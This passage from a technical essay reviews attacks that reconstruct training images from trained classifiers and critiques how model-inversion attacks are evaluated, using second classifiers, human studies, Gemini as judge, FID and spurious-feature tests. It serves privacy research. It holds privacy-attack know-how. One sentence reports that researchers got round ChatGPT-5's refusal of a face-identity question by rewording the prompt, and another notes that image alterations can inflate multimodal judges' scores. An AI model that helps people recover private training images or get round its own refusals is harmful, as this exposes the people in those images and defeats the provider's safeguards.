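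The first test of the attack used 20 points around a circle, with alternating labels. The search started from 100 random points and found all 20, with slight errors. Searching for the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs found seven of them.

The image experiments used fully connected networks, in which every first-layer neuron has a separate weight for every pixel value. The two tasks were separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and separating odd from even handwritten digits. The main networks were trained on 500 images each and correctly classified 77.6% of new photographs and 88.0% of new digits. Training started from very small first-layer weights and ran for a million passes over the data.

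The best reconstructions are slightly noisy but clearly show particular training images, down to the pose of an animal. Haim and colleagues measured the match with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Good matches, with scores above 0.4, came from training images on or near the margin, as the theory predicts. Recovery became harder as the number of training images grew from 50 to 1,000. Recovery still worked after only 10,000 passes, with training on small batches, and with biases in all hidden layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. With ordinary starting weights, the reconstructions from networks trained on 10 or 50 photographs were noticeably worse.

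The published pictures make the attack look easier than it would be for an outsider. For a training set of 500 images, Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing 1,000 candidates each time. Some of the resulting 100,000 candidates were only noise. They then compared the candidates with the real training images, averaged those that best matched each image, and displayed the closest results. An attacker without the training images could not make this comparison and would need another way to decide which candidates were real.

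Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, describe the change to the objective. The lead of the correct class's score over that of its closest rival replaces the single output:

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\nabla_\theta\Bigl[S_{y_i}(x_i)-\max_{j\ne y_i}S_j(x_i)\Bigr]$$

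For a photograph of a Labrador, the closest rival might be "golden retriever". The images on the margin are those with the smallest lead.

### Different images, same weights

Sometimes no attack can recover the training set, because different training sets can produce the same model. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives a minimal example. Fitting a straight line to the points (0,0) and (1,1) gives $f(x)=x$, and so does fitting one to (1,1) and (2,2), so the line alone isn't enough to tell which pair was used.

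*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equation in Haim and colleagues' attack has the same problem. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For images that activate the same neurons, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x)$ has the form $Ax+c$, with the same $A$ and $c$. For images of one class in this group, the equation therefore depends only on their total multiplier $\sum\lambda_i$ and weighted sum $\sum\lambda_ix_i$. Any other images with the same label, active neurons and two sums fit the equation equally well.

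Suppose two training "images" have only two pixels each, (2,0) with multiplier 1 and (0,4) with multiplier 3, and that they share a label and a set of active neurons. Their total multiplier is 4 and their weighted sum is

$$1\cdot(2,0)+3\cdot(0,4)=(2,12)$$

The single image $(0.5,3)$ with multiplier 4 gives the same totals, since $4\cdot(0.5,3)=(2,12)$. An attacker who found this image could wrongly conclude that it was in the training set, when it is a blend of two images that were. The output also changes linearly within the group, so if both originals are on the margin, the blend is too, and checking the margin would not rule it out.

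The reverse operation splits one image into two. The image (0.5,3) with multiplier 4 can become (1.5,3) and (−0.5,3) with multiplier 2 each, because $2\cdot(1.5,3)+2\cdot(-0.5,3)$ still equals (2,12). The new images can lie in any direction from the original, as long as they activate the same neurons and keep the same label.

Refael and colleagues analyzed splitting for a two-layer network at an exact stationary point. They assumed that the training images do not span the whole input space, so some pattern of pixel values is orthogonal to all of them. They proved that for any distance $r$, there is then another set of images that satisfies the equation, lies entirely on the margin, and has no member within $r$ of any training image. To construct this set, they replace every training image with two copies, one with the orthogonal pattern added and one with it subtracted. Each first-layer neuron's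 weights are a weighted sum of training images, so adding or subtracting the pattern changes no neuron's input, however strong the pattern is.

The assumption holds whenever there are fewer training images than pixel values, as with 500 CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072 values each. It can also hold for large datasets. If a corner pixel is 0 in every handwritten digit, a pattern that changes only this pixel is orthogonal to all of them. One copy of each digit would then get a bright corner, and the other would get a negative value there.

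In this example, an attacker who knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 can use that prior to reject the copy with the negative value. Any limit on pixel values also rules out the arbitrarily distant alternatives, but it may leave many nearby ones. For instance, the range from −1 to 1 in Haim and colleagues' attack would still allow moderate changes to the corner in both directions.

When the images lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, Refael and colleagues can guarantee only a limited splitting distance, which grows as training gets closer to an exact stationary point. They conclude that longer training makes a network less vulnerable. Haim and colleagues, however, observed that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both can be true. Longer training may allow more distant alternatives while also making the true images fit the equation better, and a prior can steer the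 search towards the true images.

### Does a practical search find the wrong images?

Although false solutions exist, a search may not find them. To test this, Refael and colleagues placed 500 points at random on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a handwritten digit image, and trained a two-layer network to separate them into two classes. They then ran the attack without a prior term, starting the candidates on spheres of different radii. An attacker who knows the scale of the data would start at radius 1.

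The objective ended between 330 and 332 for every starting radius, but the distance from the five best reconstructions to the true points grew as the starting radius moved away from 1. So an attacker could not have used the objective to identify the good runs. But an exact solution would have an objective of zero, so these searches did not reach the exact alternatives the theorem describes.

Shen and colleagues observed something similar when they used Haim and colleagues' method with 500 training images. The objective fell steadily throughout the search, but the reconstructions first became more similar to the training images and then less similar. Refael and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Runkel and colleagues, which found that the starting point strongly affects the result and that the attack can produce plausible images that were never in the training set.

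In a second experiment, Refael and colleagues used the network that Haim and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 and simulated shifting all training pixels by 0.5 or 5. The reconstructions showed only vague traces of a few training images after the smaller shift, and the attack failed completely after the larger one. Many of the reconstructions looked like averages of several photographs, as expected from the merging result.

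This experiment is weaker evidence than the one with the sphere. Instead of retraining the network on shifted photographs, Refael and colleagues replaced the bias $b$ of each first-layer neuron with $b-\langle w,u\rangle$, where $w$ is the neuron's weights and $u$ is the shift. The neuron then responds to a shifted photograph exactly as it did to the original, and they treat this as equivalent to retraining. But the equation also requires $w$ to be a weighted sum of the training images $x_i$, and at an exact solution $b$ equals the sum of the multipliers. Replacing every $x_i$ with $x_i+u$ therefore adds $b\,u$ to the weighted sum, so unless $b$ is zero, the shifted photographs do not satisfy the equation with their old multipliers. This may explain part of the failure, especially for the shift of 5.

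Refael and colleagues suggest a secret shift as a defence, but concede that an attacker might infer it from the model. The shift would also be hard to keep secret in a published classifier, because users need to know how to scale their pictures.

### When the solution is unique

The merging trick works because the gradient of a ReLU network is linear in the image as long as the active neurons stay the same. Shen and colleagues studied two-layer networks in which each neuron instead raises its input to a fixed power $k$. With $k=1$, the equation determines only the sum $\sum\lambda_iy_ix_i$, so the individual images cannot be recovered from it. With $k=2$, it determines only a matrix of how pairs of pixels vary together, $\sum\lambda_iy_ix_ix_i^\top$, and many sets of images can share the same matrix.

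From $k=3$ upwards, the individual margin images can become identifiable. For a neuron with weights $w$, the equation then contains the sum of $\lambda_iy_i\langle w,x_i\rangle^2x_i$. With $w=(1,1)$ and both labels equal to 1, the images (2,0) and (0,4) from the merging example contribute

$$1\cdot2^2\cdot(2,0)+3\cdot4^2\cdot(0,4)=(8,192)$$

while the blend (0.5,3) contributes $4\cdot3.5^2\cdot(0.5,3)=(24.5,147)$. The equation can now tell the blend from the originals.

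Shen and colleagues proved that the equation determines all margin images in almost every case, provided the stationary point is exact, the images are scaled to length 1, and no image is a weighted sum of the others. The theorem also requires a wide network, with at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for $k=3$ and images with $d$ pixel values. That is 307,720 neurons for a 28×28 digit and about 4.7 million for a 32×32 colour photograph, compared with 1,000 per layer in the networks that researchers have attacked. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, so it doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues, and it can't explain why the attack succeeded on ReLU networks.

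A unique solution can still be hard to find. Shen and colleagues also propose a search that replaces a candidate image with two slightly different copies when it gets stuck. They tested it on networks trained on 100 images, using an attack by Loo and colleagues that requires the network's starting weights. Of 25 CIFAR-10 photographs that at least one version of the search had reconstructed reasonably well, the new search improved the reconstructions of 21. Poor reconstructions barely changed.

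*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves a recovery result for a simpler type of network. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer, minimising the squared difference between outputs and labels. With this loss, the change in the weights is a weighted sum of contributions from all training images. If none of these contributions is too small, the attack can recover the whole training set, not just the images on the margin.

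Their theorem assumes that the training images have equal length and are at least some distance $\Delta$ apart. It also requires neurons with a smooth, bounded response, which excludes ReLU. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the best solution contains a reconstruction less than $\Delta$ away from each training image. The required width grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of training images. This width is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so much narrower networks may be vulnerable in practice. Tansley and colleagues cite earlier work in which approximate recovery becomes theoretically possible once the width is proportional to the number of images times the number of pixel values.

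The attack requires the weights from both before and after training, and an outsider usually doesn't have the starting weights. A likely exception is when a company continues training a public network on private images, because the starting weights are then public.

Tansley and colleagues also found a way to narrow the search. Ordinary gradient training changes each first-layer neuron's weights only by weighted sums of training images, so an attacker can use these changes to find the space that the images span and search only there. In a test with artificial data, this roughly halved the width needed for good recovery. It would also exclude the distant alternatives in Refael and colleagues' theorem, which require a pattern outside that space. Merged images would remain possible, because a blend of two training images lies in the same space.

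Tansley and colleagues recovered sets of 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 photographs from fully connected ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Recovery was still reasonably good from a five-layer network. They advise developers not to publish very wide networks that reach high training accuracy by memorising their data.

### From fully connected networks to VGG16

The theorem behind Haim and colleagues' attack also covers convolutional networks, but they found the search harder for these and left it to future research. They don't explain the difficulty, but shared weights are a likely cause. In a fully connected network, the weights of each first-layer neuron form a blend of whole training images, with each pixel in its original position. A few of the 1,000 neurons in Haim and colleagues' networks looked like training images before any search. A 3×3 convolutional filter for colour images has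 only 27 weights, and its gradient adds up the patches from every position, so the sum doesn't show where each patch was in the image.

VGG16's first layer has 64 filters with 1,728 weights, while a single input picture has 150,528 pixel values. Later layers have many more weights, but their equations involve feature maps instead of pixels. Pooling also discards details the attacker would need, because it keeps only the largest value in each block. Different pictures can therefore produce the same feature maps, and the later layers' equations can't distinguish those pictures.

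A network may also have too few weights to determine all the relevant images. The equations from VGG16's 138 million weights could determine the pixels of at most about 900 photographs, even if every equation supplied new information. Far more than 900 of its more than one million training photographs could be on or near the margin. A strong prior would reduce the number of unknowns, but the reconstructions would then depend partly on that prior, as they do in model inversion.

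The experiments by Refael, Shen, Tansley and their colleagues also used fully connected networks, with at most 500 training examples. Shen and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Tian and colleagues that simulates the training process to attack more practical deep networks. But success with a few hundred small pictures gives little reason to expect that anyone could extract ImageNet photographs from VGG16.

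### What a recovered margin image would explain

If someone recovered a photograph of a Labrador with trees from VGG16, it would prove that at least one training Labrador stood among trees, which class-representative samples from other methods cannot do. The multiplier would also indicate how strongly the photograph contributed to the weights, which would help explain how the classifier came to work as it does. But the multiplier applies to the whole photograph, so it would not separate the influence of the trees from that of the dog.

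The recovered photographs might not be typical of the class either. Margin images shape the boundary between classes because they are the hardest to classify, and such images may well be unusual. In the indoor-dog collection from the earlier example, about one in six "Labrador" pictures shows an empty lawn, but most empty lawns have other labels. A network that classifies every training image correctly has to separate the lawns labelled "Labrador" from very similar lawns with different labels, so the "Labrador" lawns would probably be on the margin. An attacker who recovered only margin images might get mostly empty lawns, even though about five in six "Labrador" pictures contain a dog.

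## Do reconstructions that satisfy the classifier resemble the real class?

The attacked classifier can't be used to check whether a class-representative sample looks like its class, because the search changed the picture until that classifier gave the intended label. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) warned early on that such a search may produce a picture that looks nothing like the true class, and that an attacker might mistake it for private information.

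### A second classifier as referee

Most privacy researchers use a test that Zhang and colleagues introduced with their face attack. They train a second classifier on the same private photographs, usually with a different architecture. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that this classifier gives the intended label. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) describes the second classifier as "a proxy for a human observer". *MIBench* (2024), a toolkit for comparing attacks, treats attack accuracy as the primary measure, and *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) still relies on second classifiers of this kind.

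The two classifiers in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) correctly classified 96.20% of test photographs from FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity faces, and 93.28% of those from CelebA. Those figures are for real photographs, not for reconstructions, which come from a search for images with high class probability.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that such a picture can fool both classifiers in the same way. Let $T$ be the attacked classifier, $E$ the second classifier, and $O$ an imaginary judge that is always right. If $x$ is a real photograph of class $y$ and $\hat x$ is a reconstruction, then $\hat x$ is a false positive when

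$$T(\hat x)=T(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad O(\hat x)\ne O(x)$$

It also passes the usual test if $E(\hat x)=y$. The first line defines a fooling image, which Ho and colleagues call a Type I adversarial example. (In a Type II example, a change too small for a person to notice makes the classifier give the wrong label.) Earlier research had found that adversarial examples often fool other networks too, especially networks trained on similar data for the same task, as $T$ and $E$ are in the usual test.

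### Pictures that fool both classifiers

Since no judge is always right, an earlier version of the study used people. For each question, participants saw one reconstruction beside four real photographs of the intended person, for at most 60 seconds, and judged whether they showed the same individual. About 400 people took part in each user study. The study for FaceScrub, a dataset of 530 people, had 4,240 questions.

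One of the attacks was PPA, from *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), which searches among the faces that a high-resolution generator can produce. It keeps the images that the attacked classifier labels most consistently across altered versions. Participants recognised the intended person in 67.50% of its FaceScrub reconstructions. The second classifier, an Inception-v3 network, accepted 91.39%, including 89.04% of those the participants rejected.

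Ho and colleagues tested whether Inception-v3 would accept almost any face by giving random FaceScrub names to an equal number of real photographs of strangers. Inception-v3's prediction matched the assigned name for only 0.94% of them. In another setup, where the attacked classifier was a VGG16 trained on CelebA, the second classifier accepted 97.55% of the rejected reconstructions and none of the randomly named photographs.

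The search had therefore added something to the rejected pictures that both classifiers associate with the intended person. This may be a partial likeness rather than a meaningless pattern. A random stranger usually differs from the target in age, hair and face shape, but a failed reconstruction may get several of these right and still look like somebody else. A stricter test would compare the reconstructions with real photographs of lookalikes that the attacked classifier mistakes for the target. If the second classifier rejected most of these photographs, ordinary likeness would be a poor explanation for the 89.04%.

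Acceptance by Inception-v3 did little to predict whether people would recognise a reconstruction. The classifier accepted 92.52% of the reconstructions that participants had accepted and 89.04% of those they had rejected. A reconstruction from this attack had a 67.5% chance of being one that people recognised, which rose only to 68.3% if Inception-v3 accepted it.

Ho and colleagues tried three replacements for the second classifier: MaxViT, which has a rather different architecture, an adversarially trained version of Inception-v3, and an ensemble of three networks. For the last two, the figures in the table's third column are derived from the other published percentages.

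| Second classifier | Accepted overall | Accepted when people said yes | Accepted when people said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 91.4% | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| MaxViT | 79.4% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 68.4% | 70.9% | 63.1% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 75.6% | 77.5% | 71.7% |

The adversarially trained network almost reproduces the participants' overall rate of 67.5%, but its results for individual pictures often differ from theirs. Attack accuracy can therefore match the human rate by coincidence.

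The small differences between the last two columns could also mean that the participants' answers were unreliable. If many participants had clicked carelessly, the accepted and rejected groups would contain similar mixtures of good and bad pictures, and every classifier would accept both groups at similar rates. The randomly named photographs don't rule this out, since nobody needed to judge them.

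### Good likenesses that fail the test

The second classifier can also reject pictures in which people recognise the target, as Ho and colleagues found when they re-examined defences against model inversion. One defence starts from a network trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private photographs. It reduced the success of PPA against a ResNet-101 from 84.69% to 34.17% when the second classifier judged the reconstructions, but success barely changed when human participants judged them, from 74.34% to 74.91%. The defence had apparently made the reconstructions less acceptable to the second classifier without making the faces harder to recognise.

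Ho and colleagues suggest that the defended network relies on different features than the second classifier does, so pictures that satisfy one are less likely to satisfy the other. A developer who trusted the usual test would think the private faces were much safer than they were.

Some attacks train a network to reconstruct a particular picture from the classifier's output for it. The reconstructions can look much like the originals to people, but *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a classifier correctly labelled fewer than 2% of those from a well-known attack of this type.

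They blame the training objective, which averages the squared error over all pixels. Suppose the eyes occupy 2% of a picture. An error of 0.5 in every eye pixel then adds $0.02\times0.5^2=0.005$ to the average, about as much as an error of 0.07 in every pixel of the whole picture. The network can therefore reproduce the eyes badly with little effect on the average, although a face recogniser may depend on them. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for getting the wrong label, which raised the attack accuracy but did not necessarily make the pictures better likenesses.

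### Gemini as the judge

The current version of Ho and colleagues' study replaces the second classifier with Gemini, Google's multimodal language model. It gets the same kind of question as the human participants, with one reconstruction and four real photographs, and must answer yes or no. Gemini wasn't trained specifically to sort photographs into these 530 names, so it should be less likely to share the attacked classifier's errors.

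Ho and colleagues used Gemini to re-evaluate more than two dozen combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, and found high false-positive rates throughout. In the FaceScrub setup where Inception-v3 had accepted 91.39% of the reconstructions, Gemini accepted only 28.37%. Gemini must therefore have rejected at least 69% of the reconstructions that Inception-v3 accepted.

But people had accepted 67.50% in that setup, and Gemini's figure is further from theirs than the second classifier's is. Either many participants were too lenient, or Gemini rejects too many synthetic faces, or both. Even if 91.39% is too high, the true success rate could be anywhere in a wide range.

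The researchers first tested Gemini on only real photographs, for which the correct answer is known. This shows whether it can compare ordinary portraits, but reconstructions have blurred features and odd textures that real portraits lack. The researchers also compared Gemini's answers with human labels for 215 reconstructions. Of the reconstructions that people had rejected, the second classifier accepted 43.70% and Gemini accepted 15.13%. This supports using Gemini to detect false positives. It doesn't show that Gemini's rejections are correct, since a judge that always answered "no" would have a false-positive rate of zero.

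ChatGPT-5 refused to answer the identity question, so Ho and colleagues tried a reworded prompt. A provider's rules about recognising people can therefore determine whether others can repeat the test, and rewording the prompt may change what the model is judging.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that fairly simple alterations to an image can inflate the scores that multimodal judges give. The attacks that Ho and colleagues re-evaluated targeted a classifier, not Gemini, so they were not optimized to produce such alterations. If researchers tuned attacks to Gemini's answers, its approval would become less informative for the same reason that the attacked classifier's confidence is.

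### A face has to match, a dog only has to be the right breed

The result closest to the 2018 experiment comes from Stanford Dogs, a set of ImageNet photographs covering 120 breeds. The second classifier accepted 81.98% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 74.58%, a much smaller drop than for FaceScrub. These totals don't show exactly how often the two disagreed, because Gemini may have accepted some pictures that the classifier rejected. But they do imply that Gemini rejected between 9% and 31% of the pictures that the classifier accepted.

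Dog breeds are easier to reconstruct than individual identities, because Labradors can differ in colour, size and pose, while a face with the right age, hair and expression can still belong to somebody else. Fooling images would raise the false-positive rate in both cases, but near misses matter much more for faces. Ho and colleagues' face results therefore probably overstate the false-positive rate to expect for classes such as "goldfish" or "toilet seat".

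The dog result may in turn overstate how well the 2018 method works. If an attack's generator has already learned to produce dogs from public images, even an unsuccessful search will usually return a dog, and the classifier is needed only to find the right breed. The clothing photographs that Chaplygin and Chacksfield used did not give their generator this advantage.

The choice of public images can matter a lot. In one face attack, Gemini accepted 34.46% of the reconstructions when the generator was trained on FFHQ's 70,000 portrait photographs, but 1.56% when it was trained on MetFaces, which contains 1,336 faces from works of art. Some of this drop could come from the much smaller number of images, and Gemini may be less likely to match a painted face to a photograph.

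Switching from photographs (FFHQ) to artworks (MetFaces) had less effect on human participants' judgments. For the IF-GMI attack, their acceptance rate fell from 76.88% to 62.14%, while Inception-v3's fell from 95.62% to 72.13%. Reconstructions based on photographs did better with all three judges, but the results differ on whether artworks make an attack somewhat worse or almost useless. Clothing is further from Labradors than painted faces are from photographed ones, so the 2018 pictures need to be tested separately.

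### Distance and realism scores

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, say that a successful attack should produce realistic and varied images that accurately describe each private class. Attack accuracy addresses only the last aim. Many papers therefore add two other scores.

The first score measures how close a reconstruction $\hat x$ comes to a real private image of the same class:

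$$d(\hat x)=\min_{x\in D_y}\lVert\phi(\hat x)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

Here $D_y$ contains the private images of class $y$, and $\phi$ is a list of features from a neural network. Many researchers take $\phi$ from the second classifier's last layer before the class scores. The distance is then hardly an independent check on the second classifier's label, which is computed from the same features. *MIBench* also offers FaceNet, a face-comparison network. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* uses a version trained on a separate collection of faces, which makes it less likely to share the second classifier's errors.

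Even with good features, a hundred nearly identical reconstructions can all score well if they resemble one photograph, because the distance uses only the nearest private image. The version that *Trap-MID* (2024) describes also compares reconstructions only with the target's own photographs, so it doesn't detect whether a face could be closer to somebody else. The choice of $\phi$ also matters for context features. Training a network to recognise faces encourages it to ignore backgrounds, so its features may not reflect a wrong one.

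The second score, the Fréchet inception distance or FID, compares whole collections. An Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet computes features for the private images and the reconstructions, and the score compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated images, and lower values are better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature is 1 when a picture contains grass and 0 otherwise. If 26% of the real Labrador pictures contain grass but 90% of the reconstructions do, the means differ by 0.64 and the standard deviations by 0.14, so FID is about 0.43. Unlike the nearest-image distance, FID can therefore detect when a feature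 appears in too many or too few of the reconstructions.

However, researchers usually pool all the classes before computing FID. A generator that drew perfect goldfish when asked for Labradors, and vice versa, would get the same score as one that drew both correctly. *Trap-MID* and *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* compute FID only on reconstructions that the second classifier accepts. This removes obvious failures but keeps the pictures that fool both classifiers. An attack can therefore get a good FID even if it rarely succeeds.

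*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) adds that Inception-v3 is poorly suited to extracting features from faces and that FID is inaccurate on small sets of images. FID would therefore also be inaccurate on the few published pictures from 2018.

### Checking the 2018 pictures

VGG16's confidence in the 2018 pictures would be weak evidence that they resemble its training images, because the generator was trained directly to raise that confidence. Human judgment is better in one respect, because people don't share VGG16's particular errors. But viewers can read the intended class in the 2018 captions, and Ho and colleagues in effect reveal it too by showing four real examples with their question. A fair test of the VGG16 reconstructions would show each "Labrador" beside four ImageNet Labradors in some trials and beside four dogs of another breed in others. If people said yes equally often in both, the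 reconstruction would at best show a dog, not specifically a Labrador.

A "yes" would be evidence only about the animal, because people could recognise a Labrador without paying attention to the trees, just as they would on a plain white background. Checking whether the greenery is typical would require counting the trees in ImageNet's Labrador photographs.

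## Do the regions that appear in reconstructions drive decisions on real images?

Even if every Labrador in ImageNet stood among trees, VGG16 might recognise the dogs without using the trees. Chaplygin and Chacksfield nonetheless claim that their method gives access to the "elements of images that most influence the decision" of a network.

Google researchers had made a similar inference three years earlier, in a 2015 blog post on "Inceptionism". Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka adjusted random noise until a classifier detected a chosen object, using a prior that kept neighbouring pixels similar. The images they produced for dumbbells also contained muscular arms, and they suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. That is a sensible guess about the training photographs, but it doesn't establish whether the network would recognise a dumbbell lying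 on the floor or mistake a bare arm for a dumbbell.

### How trees could get into a "Labrador"

There are at least four possible explanations for the greenery in the 2018 pictures:

- VGG16 treats greenery as evidence for "Labrador", in real photographs as well as in reconstructions.
- The generator found a leaf-like texture that raises the Labrador score only in artificial images.
- The greenery came from the clothing photographs or from the way the generator draws, and it had little effect on the score.
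- The pictures contain no trees, and viewers see them because the caption mentions them.

Clothing photographs seldom show scenery, but garments can have leafy prints, and the experimenters' colour swaps could turn a red garment green. The explanations can also combine. A print might have supplied a vaguely leafy shape, and the generator might then have strengthened that shape because doing so raised the Labrador score.

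Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks reconstructing individual photographs favour regions that matter little for classification, because these attacks minimise the average pixel error. A convincing lawn in one of these reconstructions would therefore also be poor evidence that the classifier uses lawns.

### Four tests

An experimenter can distinguish most of these explanations by changing pictures and recording what happens to the Labrador score.

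| Test | Possible result | What this would exclude | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the greenery from the reconstruction | The score falls | The greenery had no effect on the score | Whether the texture works only in artificial images |
| Add real greenery to photographs without dogs | The score rises | Greenery matters only in artificial images | Whether greenery matters when a dog is visible |
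| Replace the greenery in real Labrador photographs | The score falls | VGG16 ignores greenery when a dog is visible | How the greenery got into the reconstruction |
| Count greenery in the training photographs | It is equally common with Labradors and with other classes | VGG16 learned the cue because greenery was more common with Labradors | Whether VGG16 responds to greenery for another reason |

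These tests cannot show whether viewers imagined the trees in the 2018 pictures. But if trees raise the Labrador score in real photographs, then VGG16 responds to trees regardless of what the 2018 pictures contain.

Every edit needs a control because it also changes the picture in unintended ways. A pasted tree has artificial edges, so the experimenter should also paste in something unrelated with the same outline, such as a piece of brick wall. Recording the scores of other dog breeds also helps. If greenery raises them as much as it raises the Labrador score, it makes VGG16 more likely to classify the picture as some breed of dog, but doesn't favor Labradors over other breeds.

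Changes in probability can be misleading when the starting points differ, because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. In the earlier grass example, grass raises the Labrador probability by 0.19 when there is no dog and by only 0.09 when there is one. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, correct for this ceiling. Grass raises them by 3.2 without a dog and by 2.4 with one, so its effects in the two cases are much closer than they appear from the probabilities.

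### What a heat map of a reconstruction can show

Grad-CAM offers a quick substitute for removing the greenery from the reconstruction. It uses the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, where $k$ numbers the filters and $i,j$ give the position:

$$a_k=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\sum_k a_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

$N$ is the number of positions in a map. The weight $a_k$ is how much a small increase in filter $k$'s response changes the class score $S_c$, on average. The heat map $M$ is the sum of the filter responses at each position, weighted by $a_k$, with negative sums set to zero.

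Suppose a fur filter has weight 0.5 and a leaf filter has weight 0.1. The heat is 1.0 where the fur filter responds with 2 and the leaf filter with 0. It is 0.6 on a tree, where the fur filter responds with 0 and the leaf filter with 6. The tree therefore contributes in this picture, but less than the fur.

A map like this can suggest whether the greenery in a reconstruction contributed to the score. It can't distinguish a real cue from a texture that affects the score only in artificial images, because VGG16 would respond to both. The location is also imprecise. VGG16's last convolutional maps have 14×14 positions, and each value can depend on a region 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so heat over a tree may come partly from the dog next to it.

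### From a synthetic bird feeder to real ones

Comparing maps of synthetic and real pictures is more informative. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, as part of a search through all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder can lead to the label "hummingbird".

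Their method splits a class score into parts. The score is a weighted sum of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. For each class, they examined how the terms of this sum vary across the training photographs and used principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation. They could then write the score as

$$S_c(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l(x)+\text{constant}$$

where each $\alpha_l$ is the contribution of one direction. For "hummingbird", one of these components corresponds to bird feeders.

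To visualise a component, they started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a fixed limit, to raise $\alpha_l$. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because an ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise. A person then compared the synthetic image with the five training photographs that had the highest $\alpha_l$. Each image came with a Grad-CAM map computed from $\alpha_l$ instead of the class score.

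The person marked a component as spurious only if the synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently contained that same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Screening all the classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

To find real photographs that contained the feature but not the object, the researchers then sorted nine million photographs by $\alpha_l$ and examined those at the top. Bird feeders without hummingbirds got the label "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was an available class. Several classifiers also labelled photographs of plants with no koala as "koala", which is the closest parallel to the 2018 Labradors.

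These results rule out most alternative explanations for these features. The synthetic pictures started from plain grey, so the feeder could not have come from a garment, and the effect also occurred in ordinary photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues also checked the training photographs labelled "hummingbird" and found that 15% showed a bird feeder and another 15% showed part of one. A cue can therefore be strong even when most photographs of the class lack it.

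The researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, showing the feature without the class object, and tested many classifiers on them. They measured how often a classifier gives a higher class probability to a real photograph of the class than to one of these photographs. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.630 on average. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the standard 1,000 classes and 0.910 when trained first on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for some of the misleading objects, such as bird feeders.

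This collection includes only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers mislabeled. The scores are therefore useful for comparing classifiers, but they don't show how often classifiers label an ordinary photograph of a plant "koala".

Neuhaus and colleagues also tried removing the positive contribution of every spurious component:

$$S_c^{\text{new}}(x)=S_c(x)-\sum_{l\in\text{spurious}}\max(\alpha_l(x),0)$$

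This raised the ResNet-50's average score on the misleading photographs from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. So a feature can be enough to trigger a label without often being necessary for it. The accuracy figure averages all 1,000 classes, but the change altered the scores of only 233, so some of those may have lost considerably more than 0.6 percentage points.

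### Adding and removing sand

Instead of searching for suitable photographs, an experimenter can edit one. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, did this with Stable Diffusion, a generative model that starts from random numbers and removes noise in many small steps, guided by a text description. With a deterministic version of this process, the final picture depends only on the starting numbers $z_T$ and the text encodings $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$ at each step. The second encoding, $\varnothing_t$, normally stands for an empty description. The method changes all of these to solve

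$$\max_{z_T,(C_t),(\varnothing_t)} -L\bigl(\mathcal D(z_0)\bigr)$$

where $z_0$ is the result after the last step, $\mathcal D$ converts it into a picture, and $L$ is the loss for whatever the experimenter wants to find. The classifier's gradient passes back through the whole denoising process. Since Stable Diffusion has learned from a huge variety of pictures, it supplies a much richer prior than clothing photographs could.

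For a counterfactual explanation, the search starts from a real photograph $\hat x$ and looks for a similar picture that the classifier assigns to another class $y$. The objective is to maximise

$$\log p(y\mid x)-w\,\lVert(1-S)\odot(x-\hat x)\rVert^2$$

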